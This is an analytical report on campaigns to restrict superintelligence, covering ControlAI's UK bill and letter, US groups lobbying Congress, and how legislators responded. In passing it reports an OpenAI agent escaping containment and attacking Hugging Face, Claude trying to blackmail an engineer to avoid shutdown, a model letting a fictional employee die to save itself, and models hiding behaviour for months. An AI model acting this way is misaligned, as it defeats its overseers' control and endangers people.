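ControlAI and much of the press call the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. UK Parliament (2026) listed the motion for 8 September as "Artificial superintelligence", fifth on the agenda. Parliament then recorded the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026).

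An MP can introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule with only a title and supply the full text later, so ControlAI's draft is the best guide to what Sobel wants. The stated purpose of that draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the UK and to monitor and restrict what might lead to it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

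The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes covers AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can get round, subvert or displace the human authorities responsible. This avoids arguments about whether a machine is cleverer than people. However, the ban applies to development, so a regulator would have to judge before a system was finished whether it could subvert the authorities, and enforcement would have to rely mainly on the controls on earlier steps.

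Sobel told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said that Britain had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He followed the order of ControlAI's campaign statement, first praising AI's benefits for science and medicine and then saying that superintelligence was different and would threaten national security.

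A ban in Britain alone would have little direct effect. Baroness Berger told Ahmed in July that the country was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The duty to seek a worldwide ban matters more, but no British law could make the US or China agree to one.

The government rejected the bill at once, saying it was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was instead "exploring" narrower measures aimed at risks to national security. This was consistent with what ministers had told the Lords in January.

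The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for backbenchers' bills, and those whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot go first. A bill further down the list usually gets no debate, and one MP can block it by shouting "object". It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill that day, but it had not become law by the end of November, and the government had given no sign of changing its mind.

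### The letter to the prime minister

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. They wanted "a coalition of the willing" to tackle the threat. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service, along with Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the Labour MP John McDonnell. ControlAI published the letter.

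The letter asking for a ban is the best available test of how many supporters would go beyond the campaign statement, which doesn't mention one. In May the statement had 93 signatories at Westminster. If everyone who signed the letter was already among them, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to ask for a ban. If some were new, the share was lower. Either way, many more members signed the letter than one would expect if they had signed the earlier statement only to be polite. But the letter was only a request, and about 95% of MPs and peers did not sign it.

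On 30 November Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. It also said that Burnham would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, and that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

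This partly matches what the letter asked for. Burnham took up the G20 and spoke about losing control in terms that ministers had avoided in January. But the compact does not include a ban on superintelligence, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before any dedicated British AI law. An MP who had signed the letter could reasonably feel that the government had listened to the warning but declined the request. The timing also does not prove that the letter had any effect, because the G20 presidency would be an obvious starting point for any prime minister worried about AI.

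### Would it have happened anyway?

Politicians had plenty of reasons to worry about AI in 2026 apart from what campaigners told them. In June the US government stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, citing national security. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. In an article that month, Sobel called this "an early warning shot" and said there might not be many more. He also said he had joined ControlAI's coalition.

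The July incident can't have caused the bill, however, because a draft was already on ControlAI's website in May and Sobel had called for a ban the previous December. Backbenchers don't have government lawyers to write their bills, so without ControlAI Sobel would probably have had a shorter and vaguer proposal, or none. The incident may well have made the letter easier to sign, since it became public seven weeks before the letter and was the kind of event García Martínez had been telling parliamentarians to expect.

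In the debate of 16 June, two Labour MPs drew different conclusions from the American restrictions on Anthropic's models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited them as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers. Ward cited them as evidence of how dangerous AI was becoming, and went on to discuss superintelligence. This suggests that briefing an MP on extinction risk beforehand makes the MP more likely to see such events as a warning about losing control, although the record does not show whether ControlAI had briefed Ward.

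Some members also had reasons of their own. A former defence secretary who was retiring from the Lords wrote an article for RUSI, a defence think tank, saying that superintelligence was a threat on the scale of nuclear war. ControlAI may have prompted the article, but the article was persuasive because it drew on the former secretary's years of responsibility for nuclear weapons.

The case for ControlAI's influence is weakest for the government. Ministers answered questions and debates from December to July without changing their position. As late as 16 July, a minister answered a peer's question about AI legislation by saying that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The position changed after Burnham took office, appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, and faced the news about OpenAI's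 agent. By then more than 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement, which may have made it easier for a new prime minister to speak about human control. But the previous government had heard from most of the same people and had not changed its position.

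## How US groups brief congressional offices

In May and June 2023, an advocate who has written as Akash and later as Orpheus16 held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in Washington, and described them in a published conversation, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath). These briefings took place more than a year before ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians for meetings.

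Orpheus, who worked on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, was helping to write its response to a US Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Before going to Washington to try out the ideas, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Most thought such meetings were important but weren't sure what to advise. Several favoured going, and one prominent person advised against it.

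### The staffer meetings of 2023

Orpheus sent a short mass email to the staffers who handle technology policy, with a line or two about the Center for AI Safety and a mention of the answer to the Commerce Department. A surprising number replied. Orpheus attributes this to timing, since everyone in Congress was talking about AI and hardly anyone knew much about it, and doubts that an email on another subject would have drawn as many replies.

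A typical office has a chief of staff at the top, then a legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors. Staffers introduced Orpheus to two members of Congress.

Orpheus began by asking staffers whether they had questions or would rather hear about the Center's work. Most chose to hear about the work. Orpheus then described global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, including a licensing system, and stopped for questions. After the Center published its statement on extinction, which Orpheus had helped draft, Orpheus cited it too. Some staffers asked what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation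 or losing to China.

Orpheus had expected congressional staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few seemed sceptical and some were already worried. However, many of the worried staffers had no plans to work on the problem and didn't expect their member of Congress to either. They were glad somebody else was dealing with it.

These staffers had just been told about the danger, and many believed it, but they had about a hundred other priorities. This is some evidence against ControlAI's theory that politicians fail to act because nobody has told them. ControlAI could reply that an office also needs pressure from elsewhere. That may be true, but then the briefing is a small part of what changes an office's mind.

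About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or helping to lead someone else's. Orpheus thought that about four staffers (6% to 8% of the meetings) both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, and believes that most of the trip's value came from finding them. Orpheus also warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so they would not have said if a meeting had been a waste of time.

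Many staffers asked to see draft legislation, but Orpheus had none. The response to the Commerce Department was more than 20 pages long, and Orpheus only began carrying a summary halfway through the trip. Next time, Orpheus would bring draft legislation, business cards and a one-page summary. Orpheus also regrets listing loss of control among other dangers instead of emphasising it.

Looking back, Orpheus thought that Washington already accepted that AI mattered for national security, and that advocates now needed to explain why the usual American response to a dangerous technology, developing it before an adversary does, would fail if nobody could control the result. Orpheus also advised them to argue from American interests, because officials will judge any agreement with another country by those interests.

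### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. The group tried to supply the draft bill that congressional staffers had been asking for. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, an early interview with two of its staff, reports that the two had met more than 50 staffers and were still drafting the bill.

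The organisation had held 406 congressional meetings by May 2025, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, who also wrote the Mass_Driver posts that García Martínez quotes. Its full-time staff averaged about six over that period and reached ten only in January 2025. Two of the ten were lobbyists, who together covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

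Green-Lowe writes that the Center met "most of the people" responsible for AI policy in Congress for half an hour about once a quarter. Its 406 meetings were too few to visit every member's office even once, so this can't mean most offices. Spread over two years, the meetings would cover about 50 offices or committees a quarter. The Center probably saw a few dozen key people often and most of Congress rarely or never.

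Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard a calm, simple explanation of why. By then, the 2023 statement had made headlines around the world, and up to two years had passed since Orpheus's trip.

The Center held panels on subjects that congressional staffers already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education, to meet those who would not have answered an email about catastrophe. It also hosted happy hours. In February 2025 it brought student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

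The Center mainly asked Congress to pass its model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release if it found them inadequate. The bill also included liability rules, reporting requirements for large sales of AI chips, and emergency powers to use against a system escaping human control. The Center published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors and less on a regulator, in order to appeal to Republicans.

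Green-Lowe says a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if anyone could get it enacted and enforced. But when the Center's staff raised a ban or pause with congressional aides, they tended to get "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they talked about audits, offices invited them back to meet more senior people.

Green-Lowe offers two results as evidence that congressional offices took the Center seriously. He says three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more power and protected its officials' funding. Three also quoted its endorsement in press releases about their bills. The press releases are public, but he doesn't name the offices that accepted edits because that would break Washington's conventions. Outsiders therefore can't check his claim about the edits,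 which is the more important of the two. None of the edited bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills overall.

Green-Lowe thought Congress would act on catastrophic risk only after a mass movement had formed or an AI disaster had frightened it, and he wanted a finished bill and trusted contacts to be in place by then. He argues that advocates missed such an opening in spring 2023, when warnings from Bengio and Altman alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. Orpheus's experience supports his point about the lack of a policy, since staffers were asking for a bill that nobody had written.

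The Center closed in 2025, before it could test the plan. It needed about $133,000 a month, and by May it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe had applied to Open Philanthropy and at least half a dozen other funders without success, and says that none gave him a specific criticism. The Center had also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members amid disagreements about direction.

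A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal, who works in government relations, suggested another reason: press coverage had tied AI safety groups to their wealthy donors, which made it riskier for those donors to fund work on federal policy. Because a lobbyist's contacts are personal, the closure meant that staffers who had met with the Center every quarter had to get to know someone else.

### ControlAI in Washington

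ControlAI's US arm started briefing congressional offices in mid-2025, around the time the Center for AI Policy was running out of money. From the start, it has asked lawmakers to support a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, a request the Center had dropped. It won't support a moratorium on data centres, because that would not address the risk of extinction.

By April 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, or about 3% of members and 17% of offices. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, with a second employee joining in the last month, for an average of 1.2 full-time staff. But ControlAI elsewhere counts its US briefings from mid-2025, which would make the period about nine months. In that case, the monthly rate was only a little over half of what the five-month figure implies.

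With a budget of $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress. Miotti and colleagues think this team could in principle meet every member within three to six months. ControlAI's faster rate so far is about three members for each month of an employee's time. The plan is optimistic, because 18 people working at that rate would need ten months to meet all 535 members, and longer if those who have already agreed were the most willing. It is realistic if a meeting with any staffer in a member's office counts, since the team would then need only two months.

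*(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), a ControlAI job advertisement, gives the fullest description of the daily work. The new employee would email dozens of staffers in the morning, help a senior colleague with a briefing over lunch, meet with offices in the afternoon and improve the briefing materials in the evening. Candidates don't need a technical background or AI safety experience, but they must be able to hear "no" dozens of times. The job pays $90,000 to $160,000 a year.

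ControlAI advertised a job for someone to focus on Republicans and the national security community, and considered military or intelligence experience a strong advantage. Candidates also had to be willing to discuss extinction. ControlAI is therefore choosing staff to suit a Republican Congress without changing its message.

### Groups that disclose lobbying on superintelligence

In the US, an organisation that pays people to lobby Congress must register once it spends more than a modest amount. It must then report on its lobbying every quarter and again when the work ends, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. A group that employs its own lobbyists is both the registrant (the organisation that does the lobbying) and the client (the organisation it lobbies for).

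The AI Policy Network, a non-profit that wants the government to prepare for very powerful AI, lobbies on its own behalf. It disclosed lobbying on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, and used the same words in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the previous quarter. Jeffrey Starr says in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* that much of the group's work aims to reduce the risk of humanity losing control of such systems.

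The Network hires people with many political contacts, whereas ControlAI recruits people without any. The Network's second report lists seven lobbyists. Two are former Republican congressmen, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson; Ferguson joined after the first report. The other five used to work for members of Congress, three for Republicans and two for Democrats.

An outside firm, Skyline Capitol, also registered to lobby for the Network. It listed Clay White as its contact, and White is also one of the seven lobbyists named in the Network's own report. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives a total of $130,000 that the firm reported over four filings. An organisation must include payments to outside firms in its own lobbying expenses, so adding the firm's figures to the Network's would count that money twice.

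The Network listed 14 bills by name in the first quarter of 2026 and 18 in the second, along with spending and defence bills. Eight of the 18 are about AI chips and the export controls that keep them from China. Others would protect whistleblowers at AI companies or require reports of AI incidents. None would ban superintelligence, and many members could support most of them without having thought about extinction. The reports don't show how the lobbyists divided their time, so it is unclear how many of their conversations the line about superintelligence describes.

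Other groups' records reveal less. ControlAI's US arm registered to lobby for itself from 1 July 2025, and in March 2026 also became the client of an outside registrant. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) describes its lobbying in general terms, as concerning artificial intelligence and its implications. The Center for AI Policy's main concern was catastrophe, but the only bill ProPublica lists for it is the AI Labeling Act of 2023, which is about telling people when content is AI-generated.

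Lobbyists also don't have to say on the forms which offices they visited. The Network reports only that it lobbied the Senate and the House. The forms therefore show that these groups lobby and who does it for them, which is more than Westminster offers, but they can't confirm ControlAI's 18 members or the Center's 406 meetings.

### Volunteer lobby days

Constituents can also ask for meetings, and unpaid volunteers don't have to register as lobbyists. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* is for people who have never lobbied before. Voters in a US state can approach at least three offices, those of their representative and two senators. PauseAI tells readers to expect to wait four to six weeks for a meeting, and to call if they get no answer within two weeks. It recommends meeting with the Washington office, even by video call, rather than visiting the local one, because Washington staff handle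 policy while local staff mostly help constituents with their problems.

The guide divides a half-hour meeting into four parts:

- **Introductions** take five minutes.
- **The problem** takes ten, and includes a personal story. In the sample, a parent is frightened for a child's future because AI could help someone make pathogens or hack nuclear launch systems.
- **The request** takes five. The volunteer asks whether the member will co-sponsor a particular bill, meaning formally add their name to it. The staffer will probably promise to get back to them.
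- **Questions for the staffer** take the last ten, and cover the member's priorities and what else is happening in Congress.

The volunteer sends thanks straight away, repeats the request two weeks later, and tries to arrange another meeting after a month or more.

PauseAI US, which is largely separate from the global PauseAI, organised these meetings on a larger scale in April 2026. Its invitation, *PauseCon US*, listed workshops on how to meet with Congress, followed by visits to the offices of participants' representatives and senators and a demonstration outside the Capitol. Felix De Simone, the organising director, arranged meetings for at least 60 people, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by a participant who works at MIRI but attended in a personal capacity.

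Volunteers were to begin by asking for a treaty between the US and China to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and for a public statement about extinction risk. If that was too much, they could ask the member to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would have the government test advanced AI systems. They also asked members of the foreign affairs committees for a hearing on extinction and a possible treaty, and members of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill had stalled, to help get it to a vote.

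The organisers also prepared volunteers for the objection that China would carry on regardless. They suggested replying that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that bitter enemies made agreements during the Cold War, and that inspectors could verify a halt because advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain.

In a talk to volunteers, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, advised them to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's consent. One participant thought this was good advice for a think-tank expert but too fussy for a constituent, and noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign. Leahy also recalled a staffer who asked whether his group were "the idiots who want China to win". He replied that stopping alone would obviously be dumb and that the US should negotiate, as it did in the Cold War, which reportedly made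 the staffer pause.

Over two days the participant joined meetings with staff from four House and Senate offices, but nobody was free at a fifth. The only member they met was Veronica Escobar of Texas, who had agreed to a meeting but was delayed by a vote and could only stop by to say hello. One staffer asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and another whether the group talked to the AI companies. Pairing someone who could explain the technology with someone who knew the policy worked well. But the offices all belonged to Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-controlled committees, so asking them for hearings was of limited use.

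The participant thought the meetings had made progress but found it hard to say how much, because being polite is part of a staffer's job. Orpheus gave the same reason. PauseAI US can at least repeat the exercise at little expense. It says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. At the conference, another volunteer described contacting a representative's office for weeks until it changed its mind.

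### Audits or a ban

The four efforts that described their meetings asked for quite different things.

| Effort | People | Meetings | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus, May and June 2023 | 1 | 50 to 70 | Comments on ideas for regulation |
| Center for AI Policy, June 2023 to May 2025 | About 6 on average | 406 | A law requiring audits of advanced AI |
| ControlAI's US arm, to April 2026 | 1, then 2 | 18 members and over 90 offices | A global ban on superintelligence |
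| PauseAI US, April 2026 | At least 60 volunteers | No total published | A treaty to halt advanced AI |

ControlAI's and the Center's figures for meetings per employee aren't comparable, although ControlAI's is far higher. The Center's count of six people included researchers, press officers and managers, while ControlAI's count of 1.2 leaves out colleagues in London who wrote the materials and ran the email campaigns. The Center also returned to the same offices every few months, which takes more time per new contact but may be worth more.

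The more important disagreement is over whether to ask for a ban. Green-Lowe found that the request ended meetings. ControlAI and PauseAI US lead with it, and offices keep agreeing to see them. Those meetings don't prove Green-Lowe wrong, because offices agree to them before hearing the request. He also notes that even unwelcome groups can usually see a junior staffer once or twice. Repeat invitations from senior staff would be better evidence, but neither group has published a count.

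However, Green-Lowe was describing meetings from before mid-2025. AI has become much more capable since then, so a staffer who stared blankly at the idea of a ban in 2024 might react differently now. Nobody has tested this by making both requests to similar offices in the same month.

PauseAI US takes a middle way. It asks first for a pause but says that strong regulation would still leave the world better off, and its volunteers carry a bill to offer as a compromise. The AI Policy Network lobbies on the same bill. De Simone, who worked on state environmental campaigns before joining PauseAI US, sees another advantage in asking for a treaty because it answers the claim that the US must build advanced AI first to beat China. A law that covered only American companies would invite that objection.

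### How Washington differs from Westminster

García Martínez could usually ask a parliamentarian for a signature in person, but advocates in Washington usually depend on a staffer to pass the request to the member. That is why they put so much effort into one-page summaries and follow-up emails, and why both Orpheus and Green-Lowe wanted long-term contacts more than a successful first meeting.

Staffers also expect visitors to ask for action from Congress, usually on a bill. By contrast, a British MP can sign ControlAI's statement before anyone has drafted a law. Orpheus lost credibility by arriving without a draft bill. Green-Lowe says offices often asked what other groups thought of his draft, because they preferred to support bills that could pass. They also asked which part of the public he represented. Volunteers from the member's own district already have an answer, but the Center recruited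 students and approached trade associations partly to get one.

Co-sponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment for a politician than making a pledge, since it ties them to particular wording that opponents can attack. Asking for co-sponsors also makes a narrow bill more attractive than a broad warning. An advocate who fears extinction may end up spending the meeting on chip exports because the committee is considering a bill on them.

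Party also matters more. García Martínez gives all parties the same message, and Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* tells American advocates to do the same. In its guide, PauseAI tells volunteers to connect AI to whatever the member cares about, such as jobs or national security. A volunteer can follow both pieces of advice by opening with the member's concern and then giving the same message. The Center for AI Policy went further and changed what it was asking for by rewriting its bill for Republicans.

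Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network started from national security when he testified in June 2025 to the House committee on competition with China. Beall (2025) told its members that headlines about an AI race with China were right, but that there were two races. One was the familiar competition for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. Agreeing with them about that race let him present the danger of uncontrollable AI separately. People who would reject a call to slow down will listen to this approach, though some of them may remember only the race they already believed in.

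Orpheus warns against guessing a member's views from their party. Both parties are internally divided over AI, and Orpheus points out that Ronald Reagan, a Republican with a hawkish reputation, championed arms control talks.

### No American conversion rate

None of these groups publishes a conversion rate for Congress. ControlAI's rate for the UK is about one in two, by Andrea's count. For the US, it gives only the number of briefings and the number of messages from constituents. The Center for AI Policy counted meetings, events and press mentions. The AI Policy Network and PauseAI US have not published a total for their recent meetings. Orpheus's estimate of four committed allies from 50 to 70 meetings is the closest to a conversion rate, but some of the four may have been worried about AI before Orpheus met them.

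Congress publishes the names of co-sponsors, so a group could calculate the share of offices it briefed that later co-sponsored the bill it asked them to support, and compare that with the share among similar offices it had not briefed. PauseAI US could do this now with the AI Risk Evaluation Act. ControlAI could not have done so in April 2026, because the bill to ban superintelligence did not reach Congress until September.

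Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* encourages American volunteers to persist because "1 in 3 took a public stance after hearing the case". That figure comes from British parliamentarians, most of whom attended in person and only had to sign a four-sentence statement. A volunteer who meets a legislative assistant and asks for a treaty with China should expect to hear "yes" much less often.

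## How members of Congress responded

There is no conversion rate for the US briefings, so the best guide to what they achieved is what members of Congress have said and done in public. Far more members now say they worry about losing control of AI than did in 2024. When they explain why, they mostly cite AI companies' own experiments, accidents and employees.

### Lieu and Obernolte in 2024

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in 2023 that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him, and he signed the statement on extinction. But in 2024, while co-chairing a House task force on AI, he told Politico that he wasn't convinced Congress had to crack down on the most advanced models. He said that maybe people should be scared of them, but that to legislate he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

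Lieu's response doesn't fit well with ControlAI's theory that politicians fail to act because nobody has told them about the danger. He knew about the warning and had endorsed it by name, but he still couldn't see what law should follow from it. The 2023 statement didn't help him, because it doesn't describe how the harm would happen.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, was more dismissive. He called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic, accepting that AI could do serious harm but not through "an army of evil robots". Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, so safety groups were not the only ones explaining AI to Congress.

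### The hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Beall asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them.

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the official transcript, records two members directly addressing Beall's argument. One was Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, who said his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether such a failure anywhere could create an independent AI that every country would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers.

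Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what red line the US could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then added that the US had to win the race. The two may have agreed on less than it seemed, because Moran had asked about stopping China, while Beall had described a point that is dangerous for whichever country reaches it.

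Other members' worries came from Anthropic. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter about an experiment in which the company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies publish this kind of research. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that such hidden behaviour was very hard to find. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt much better. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, raised another experiment, in which a model let a fictional employee die to save itself. He also mentioned something Clark had told members "in a previous meeting". The only private briefing documented in the transcript was therefore given by an AI company.

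Krishnamoorthi opened the hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and promised to introduce an AGI Safety Act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. He made the promise before any witness had spoken, so Beall's spoken testimony can't have prompted it.

Of the 14 members who asked questions, only these four raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control. Most of the others asked about chips, electricity, jobs or Chinese espionage. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he asked whether attention to safety would slow the US down. Clark said it wouldn't, since airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, but Mahnken said too much attention to safety absolutely would.

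Congressman Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took superintelligence as seriously as Beall did but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He said the first country to build it would probably become the superpower of the century, and that the US should pursue dominance in AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. A briefing that convinces a member that superintelligence is possible may therefore lead that member to support building it quickly.

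People who follow AI safety were delighted with the hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called the members' awareness "unthinkable just months ago", and thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought Congress had never discussed AGI so seriously. Both were comparing the hearing with a very low starting point. Transformer also noted that Congress seemed ready to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, a proposal the Senate later rejected.

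### How common such views were

*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, January 2026) reviews every member of Congress's position on AGI. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all humanity, and how much they focused on China.

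The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list names 21, with a short note on whether each also worries about safety:

| View of AI safety | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 9 | 2 |
| Somewhat or possibly worried | 1 | 2 |
| Not clearly worried, and mostly focused on competing with China | 1 | 6 |

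About 2% of Congress clearly both believed in AGI and worried about its safety. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to take AGI seriously, but most of the Republicans who did were thinking about losing a race to build it.

zroe1 warns that the scores are noisy, that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, and that politicians often change their minds. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores. The list also leaves out Ritchie Torres, despite what he said at the hearing, so it probably missed others. A reader who works in politics added that public statements are a poor guide to votes, because every bill has flaws that give a worried member an excuse to oppose it.

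The list gives little sign that briefings created these views. *What Washington Says About AGI* notes that three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, programmed neural networks in the 1990s, long before he toured the Center for AI Policy's exhibits in 2025. Lieu studied computer science, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was taking a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

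Repeating the review would cost about $300. A group could run it before and after a round of briefings and compare the members it met with those it didn't. It would learn more this way than by counting meetings.

### The roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited company executives, academics and policy experts to a roundtable on AI and American power. The discussion soon turned to whether AI might destroy the country, according to a news story that the Office of Rep. Dave Min republished as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

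Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said he didn't think AI would kill us. But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

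Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was hopeful about new cures but doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked what districts could do to attract AI firms. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force, which was nearly the opposite of Crane's concern.

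Beall spoke at this event too, so a safety group again had a documented role. But the story reports him warning that the US could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security, and doesn't mention extinction. Many members were openly anxious about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's announcement explains their anxiety better than anything a campaigner is known to have told them.

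Dave Min, a California Democrat, said at the roundtable that he feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. The journalist Anusha Mathur put him among AI's critics when she sorted 256 members by their statements and bills for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. When she asked whether he agreed, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to the mixed group. She moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical category in this way.

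Even after those changes, nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical of AI and nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive. zroe1 found no such divide over AGI, but Mathur was measuring whether members liked AI and wanted to regulate it, which is a different question.

The Republicans gave her their reasons. Tom McClintock of California expects AI to greatly improve life for everyone, and thinks it will do so best with little government involvement. Vince Fong, also from California, said that more regulation now would stifle innovation and deprive the country of the benefits. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. A member could understand the risks and still make any of these arguments, so a full briefing on extinction might not change their minds.

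### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

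By comparison, ControlAI had met 18 members by April. Coxon's warning was much like the campaigners', but it came from an insider who had made a personal sacrifice to give it. Earlier briefings may have made some offices more willing to listen, though no one has published evidence of that.

Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main reason the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and two leading Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were discussing a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI was urging congressional offices to pass safety rules that same week. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says the senators were building on a bill from the previous Congress, so the resignation revived an existing proposal.

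By then Lieu and Moran were sponsoring a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A model that nobody can turn off is the kind of specific harm Lieu had asked about in 2024. Moran is the member whom a safety group's witness most plausibly influenced, given his red line at the 2025 hearing. But after Coxon's warning he still wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking.

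Obernolte's position had changed less. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to state in published safety plans whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Their bill would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years. He now accepted that the law should address catastrophe, but a duty to publish is much less strict than the licences he had rejected.

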